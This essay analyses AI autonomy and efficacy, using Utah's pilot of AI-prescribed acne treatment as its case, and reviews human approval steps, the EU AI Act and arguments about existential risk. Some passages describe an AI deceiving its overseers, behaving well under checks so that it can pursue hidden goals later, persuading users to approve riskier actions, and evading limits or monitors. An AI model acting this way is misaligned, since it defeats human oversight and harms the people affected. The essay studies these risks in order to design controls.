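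ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that patients verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. After 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the prescription can go to the patient or to a local pharmacy. Patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to one of the company's clinicians.

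The most useful effect to grade is the issuing of a prescription. Someone must still dispense the medicine and the patient must apply it, but the same is true when a dermatologist prescribes. Refusals need their own entry, because a patient whom the AI wrongly turns away may go without treatment.

**Human steps.** The published accounts agree that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. After that, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review every case afterwards. In the final stage, they routinely review only a sample. The details differ:

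| Detail | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the first 100 patients | Two physicians, independently | A physician |
| Review of every case afterwards | At least weekly | Daily |
| Routine review in the final stage | 10% of prescriptions each month | A sample each week |

ABC News reports that physicians in the final stage will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. The accounts don't make clear when sampling begins. ABC News says the middle stage includes up to 500 patients, so sampling could begin after a total of 500. KSL reports that the middle stage covers about the next 500, which would put the total at about 600.

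The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol, and an assessor should use those documents to settle these points. The parties can amend the proposal in writing, so the assessor has to state which version they used.

**Grades.** Using the company's account, the main entries are as follows.

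| Entry | First 100 patients | Review of every case afterwards | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that needs a person before a prescription goes out | Physicians approve it | None | None |
| Routine cases that a physician sees | All | All | About 10% of prescriptions |
| Longest wait for a routine review | Review comes first | About a week | About a month, or no review |
| Efficacy for issuing a prescription | None | High | High |
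| Efficacy for keeping a patient on a treatment | None | Low | Low if a physician reviews the case, otherwise high |
| Treatments the AI can choose | Preapproved, for the skin only | Same | Same |
| Can a physician undo the effect? | Can refuse the prescription | Can stop treatment, but not undo a reaction | Same, if the physician learns of the problem |

The middle stage is the hardest to grade, because Dung's scale doesn't cover people who review an AI's actions only afterwards. A physician who reviews cases weekly is monitoring the AI in one sense, but can't stop a prescription that has already gone out. It seems best to grade two effects separately. The AI's efficacy is high for issuing the prescription, because nobody can step in beforehand, but low for keeping the patient on the treatment, because the physician can end it at the next review.

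Whether review is daily or weekly matters for the same reason. A patient who uses an unsuitable cream every night could apply it once before a daily review, but up to seven times before a weekly one.

The AI would probably be E.2 throughout on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, because its impact is constrained and its environment remains mediated, since the patient still has to apply the medicine. The grade wouldn't change when physicians stopped approving prescriptions, or when they stopped looking at most of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj's autonomy score reflects these changes better, rising from 1 while physicians approve everything to about 3 while they review every case afterwards, and about 4 once they see only samples and escalated cases.

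Utah is considering its own classification of clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft legislation, which the state posted on 24 November. A system is "assistive" if nothing happens until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterward. An "integrated autonomous" system makes medical decisions without meaningful review. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Nolla's AI would be assistive for its first 100 patients. After that, it could be directive if its stage rules count as an approved protocol, but it also seems to fit the integrated autonomous category, because review comes too late to be meaningful.

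An unsuitable acne cream usually does limited harm to one person, so the size of the effect depends largely on the number of patients. That number is small at first and has no published limit in the final stage.

To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The first two conditions are weaker evidence than they sound. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of the first 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. If none of the first 500 did, it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

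At 95% agreement, physicians would disagree with 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions. They can find all 50 if they review every case, but a 10% sample would include only about five. The other 45 would come to a physician's attention only through a side effect, a weekly check-in or a message from the patient. Many of these disagreements might be harmless, such as a preference for a different cream, so the assessor would need to know what they were about.

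Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like any approval rate, this figure doesn't measure how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. Even when two physicians review a prescription independently of each other, the same AI may influence both.

**Missing data.** KSL reports that the company sends the state monthly reports on matters such as how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed. A complete assessment would also need:

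- the number of prescriptions that physicians rejected or changed, and why
- the share of planted errors that they catch
- the number of patients the AI turned away, and how many of them a physician would have treated
- the time between each prescription and its review
- the number of treatments that physicians stopped, and how long patients had already used them
- the hours that physicians spend on approvals, reviews and messages

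Outside auditors vetted by the state may be able to check some of this, because the state's agreement lets the company share patient data with them if names and other identifying details are removed.

The company says that the approval stage will last at least four weeks and the next stage at least eight. Counting from 5 October, the AI could begin issuing prescriptions without prior approval on 2 November at the earliest, and sampling could not begin before 28 December. The period between those dates is the best time to collect the missing figures, because physicians will review every case. Once they review only a sample of prescriptions, patients whom the AI wrongly turned away will not appear in the sample.

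## What the result shows about autonomy, risk and responsibility

When physicians stop approving Nolla's prescriptions in advance, the AI's efficacy for issuing them rises from none to high. Most people would say that the AI had become more autonomous. An efficacy finding mainly adds detail about particular effects, including which ones people can stop, whereas an autonomy rating describes how much a system needs people overall.

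### Two scales of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0 to A.5, adapting the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues instead name five roles a user can have. The two scales roughly match.

| Level | What the system does | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as its user dictates | None |
| A.1 | Does one task automatically, with the rest under direct oversight | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
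| A.2 | Does several tasks, while the user stays ready to take over | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
| A.3 | Does most tasks, but needs the user's input on critical decisions | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads |
| A.4 | Does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| A.5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Observer: can read the logs and switch the agent off |

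The match is only approximate because the A levels depend partly on the system's capability, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their example is a research agent that has the same model, tools and environment at all five levels. The agent suggests search queries and summarises whatever the user asks it to when the user is an operator, but produces a whole report from a single request when the user is an observer.

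To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding more help in each round until it succeeds often enough. The result depends on whether the tester leaves the agent's approval steps in place. If they stay, a capable agent stalls as soon as it needs someone's approval, so the result reflects its design. Removing them lets the tester measure the agent's ability, but an assessor of a deployed system needs to leave them in.

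### What the published profiles leave out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their scales to four older systems, including the Go program AlphaGo from the 2010s, ChatGPT-3.5 from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. They note that a system's profile can change with its tools and deployment. The last column of the table below adds what Dung's definition would imply.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy on their matrix | Efficacy in the narrower sense |
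|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | Low, because its moves change only a simulated game |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | A.2 | E.2 | None, because a reader has to act on its text |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | None to high, depending on the tool and the approvals |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | High for most driving, none where a worker must confirm a manoeuvre |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but a bad move by AlphaGo loses a game, while a bad command from Claude could delete someone's files. The rating also doesn't show how differently they rely on people. AlphaGo needed people to start and end its games and deal with technical problems, but nobody supervised its moves. Claude could carry out long sequences of actions, some of which changed things outside the conversation.

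The efficacy grades separate the two systems, but Claude's grade of E.3 doesn't show which of its effects need a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that Claude acted mainly through people and could sometimes act more directly through software. A company deciding whether to let Claude handle refunds would need to know whether it would issue them through software or through a person.

A system with a low autonomy rating can also have high efficacy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five user roles with five levels of what an agent can reach. At the lowest level, the agent works only with the text it receives. The higher levels add, in order, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, the power to make changes that are easy to undo, and the power to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

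One of their examples is a "supertool", which updates a database record or sends a formal notice whenever an official tells it to. Its autonomy is low because the official starts every step. But the official gives the command before seeing the tool's output, and nobody has to check the entry before it reaches the database. If the tool changes the wrong person's record, nobody has had a chance to reject the change. In Dung's terms, the tool's efficacy for changing records is low if the official is watching and high if not, even though the official is an operator, the role with the most control.

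Their "autonomous monitor" has the opposite combination. It is highly autonomous, continuously scanning new legislation and posting summaries on an internal dashboard while a supervisor watches for exceptions. But it cannot change any official record, and its summaries have no further effect unless somebody acts on them.

Safin and Balta argue that the more an agent works without people, the less its tools should be able to change, since fewer people will be there to correct its errors. They also point out that approval doesn't make an action reversible, so a payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

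### "Autonomy" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "autonomy" more loosely than any of these scales. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

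Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system need only produce an output that no human has exactly specified to meet the autonomy condition, even if a person entered all the data and the output is only a recommendation. An advisory system that recommends Ford stock therefore meets the condition as easily as an agent that buys it.

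The Act's notion of autonomy combines producing an output unaided, affecting the world without mediation, and working without intervention. It leaves out learning, which Dung counts as part of autonomy. The Act treats learning during use as "adaptiveness", which an AI system may have but doesn't have to. The Act's term "influence" is broad, since a recommendation influences the world if a customer follows it.

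The Act's definition of an AI system sets a low bar, which makes sense because it determines which systems the law covers. But a company that reports that its product meets the definition has disclosed almost nothing about the product's efficacy. The definition doesn't cover whether anyone must act before an output takes effect, whether that person ever refuses, or how large the effect is. In its guidelines, the European Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration for providers designing human oversight. It distinguishes direct manual control from arrangements in which people delegate to automated controls or supervise through them, but it doesn't set out a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous operation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

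### Dung's argument about risk

Efficacy also matters in the debate about existential risk, here the possibility that AI could disempower humanity. The usual worry is that an AI more intelligent than people, with goals that leave out human well-being, would improve itself and gather resources because these help with almost any goal. Dung assumes, while granting that this is controversial, that such an AI would need agency as well as intelligence. The part of the argument that concerns efficacy has five steps:

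1. A system without efficacy relies on people to affect the world.
2. If the system begins to act against their interests, people can notice.
3. People who notice can stop helping it.
4. Without their help, the system has little influence on the world.
5. Such a system therefore cannot escape human oversight, accumulate resources and disempower humanity.

By definition, a system that lacks efficacy for a particular effect relies on people to produce that effect. The argument therefore applies to the whole system only if every important effect needs a person.

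Dung also applies the conclusion to systems whose efficacy is "low", which goes too far. Such a system already acts by itself, so a supervisor can't stop it by withdrawing help and has to interrupt it in time with a working control. The argument is much stronger for systems with no efficacy at all.

Whether people would notice is doubtful, given that most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. In Dung's favour, disempowering humanity would presumably take many steps, and even a poor reviewer has many chances to object. If a reviewer refuses 5% of harmful actions, and each refusal is independent of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 harmful actions is:

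1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But someone might refuse one odd request without realising that the system is working against them. Each step might look harmless on its own, and different people might approve different steps. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

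People who notice a problem may also be unable or unwilling to stop helping the system. An employee may lack the authority to switch it off, and a company that has dismissed the staff who set its prices may not manage without its pricing agent. If one company stops, another may carry on. Stopping also does not undo what the system has already done, and a program that someone approved last month may still be running.

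Dung concedes three exceptions. People might deliberately use an AI to suppress or kill others. They would know what it was doing and help it for that reason, so its dependence on them would not protect anyone else. An AI might also cause massive harm by deceiving the people it interacts with, who would then see no reason to withdraw their help. Finally, experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI could win over some of the people it needs without deceiving them.

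The remaining exception is that a system without efficacy might acquire it. For example, a coding agent that needs approval for every command could propose a script that runs each night. Once its user approves the script, later runs need no approval. People can also give a system efficacy that it didn't propose. A Robinhood customer who gets tired of tapping "approve" can switch approvals off, and Nolla's AI gains efficacy on a schedule agreed on by the company and the state.

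A finding of no efficacy should therefore be dated, and the assessor should repeat the assessment whenever the tools, permissions or staffing change. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for autonomy, in which an independent body certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate and the developer must renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

With these limits, Dung's argument supports the view that needing human help is an obstacle for a dangerous AI, and a greater one when the helpers are attentive and able to refuse. But it doesn't imply that every system with high efficacy is dangerous. A robotic vacuum cleaner has high efficacy for cleaning floors but no long-term plans. Dung thinks an AI would need goals and long-term planning to disempower humanity, and that autonomy would add to the danger.

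### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people increase as users give up control (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They consider how five levels of agent autonomy affect 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. The model chooses between branches of the program at the second level, how to use its tools at the third, and which steps to take and when to stop at the fourth. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

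Mitchell and colleagues find possible gains as well as losses for some values, because more independent agents can be more helpful and efficient. They find that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with each level of autonomy. They object in particular to the top level, where an agent writes its own code and might get around the limits its developers set. Developers of less independent agents control what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders.

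They also cite an incident in 1980 when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. This is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a launch, but it is a reason to deny a system efficacy over missiles, whether or not the system can write code.

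Their levels of autonomy don't closely match efficacy. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed copy of a project reaches the top level of their table, even though it can't change anything outside. An agent with a ready-made payment tool sits lower, although it could empty a bank account. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the sealed agent. But by that definition, the danger depends on what lies beyond the constraints, and finding that out requires assessing efficacy.

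In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, because of the risk to users' bank accounts. That claim is now out of date, since Robinhood's agents can buy shares without asking the user first.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both significantly limited and robustly aligned (they reliably serve what people want). A Go program that plays against itself might satisfy all three conditions. Feng and colleagues likewise think that an agent whose user only observes may be justified in a closed environment. They add that human intervention can make results worse, for example when the information is too complex for the user to understand.

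An assessor can test whether efficacy is "wholly contained" by looking for paths out of the closed environment. The search has to include the people who read the system's output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded ChatGPT-3.5 E.2 even though it had no tools, because its answers could influence what people thought and decided.

### The case for fewer approvals

People can oppose full autonomy without having to approve every step an agent takes. The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They recommend requiring human decisions at chosen points, based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Operators can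 relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable, rather than giving it more autonomy by default.

OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, is one existing example. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Singapore's guidelines list four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

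Requiring fewer approvals increases a system's efficacy without necessarily making it less safe. A person who reviews three important actions a day may provide more protection than one who clicks through three hundred. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity see approval fatigue as a serious weakness. They also cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

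This makes it more important that people can interrupt the agent. Bengio and colleagues want operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls outside the agent's reach. An operator might respond gradually, first slowing the agent's use of its tools, then cutting off its access to sensitive systems, and shutting the agent down only in a serious case. Such controls would help fill the gap in Dung's argument about supervised systems, where withdrawing help is not enough.

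Earned autonomy is weak against Dung's scenario because an agent with harmful goals might behave well while people are checking, then use the freedom it has earned to pursue those goals. A record of good behaviour under approval can't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues state that their companion report does not address agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals. Their approach therefore suits agents that might make mistakes or be compromised by attackers better than agents that might be hiding harmful goals.

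Trust in an agent should also depend on which actions it has performed reliably. If an agent has filed 1,000 receipts correctly, that is some reason to trust it with receipts, but not with paying suppliers. Operators should relax approval requirements for one type of action at a time, starting with those that are easy to undo.

### Who is responsible

Chan and colleagues hold that attributing agency to an AI system shifts no moral responsibility from people to the system, even when the system causes harm without human mediation. They attribute agency to some systems because they think developers don't fully control how those systems behave. They compare the people behind an AI to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They would also look beyond individuals to pressures such as economic incentives and company culture.

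The employer comparison works well for a system with high efficacy. A customer who switches off a trading agent's approvals has decided to let it act unchecked, much as an employer trusts a new recruit with the company's money. The comparison is less helpful for dividing responsibility among the customer, the brokerage and the model's developer, each of whom controls only part of the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues note that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are at an early stage.

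A finding of no efficacy doesn't settle who is responsible either. It means someone had to approve or carry out the action, but that person may have had ten seconds to decide and no way to spot the error. In that case, the people who designed the approval step share the blame.

Ordinary people's judgements about such cases depend heavily on who chose the harmful method. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read short stories in which an AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. In one of the five experiments, 159 people each read one of three versions of the story. They then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

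| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI did the hacking itself in every version, and Carro and Lagnado say they kept its efficacy the same throughout. The large shift in blame therefore came from who chose the method. Letting the AI choose the aim as well made no significant difference to how much participants saw it as the cause.

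In another experiment, the AI told a person to hack the accounts, and the person did it. The AI had no efficacy over the theft, but participants still gave it an average of 57 for blame. That is higher than the 47 it received when it did the hacking on a user's orders, although the two figures come from different groups. People apparently don't blame only whoever carries out the final step.

Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, whether the company had ignored its safety test results or never run the tests.

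These experiments describe how people judge, not how they ought to. They tested one kind of crime, using invented stories and participants from two rich countries. They didn't vary whether a person had to approve the AI's action, so they can't show how an approval step changes blame. A future experiment could keep the AI's choice of method the same and vary only whether the user has to click "approve" first and how much the user can see before clicking.

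When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The user had done the same thing in both versions. An assessor's report that names a system's model, planner and payment tool separately could have the same effect on its readers, so it should also name the people who connected those parts and gave them permission to act.
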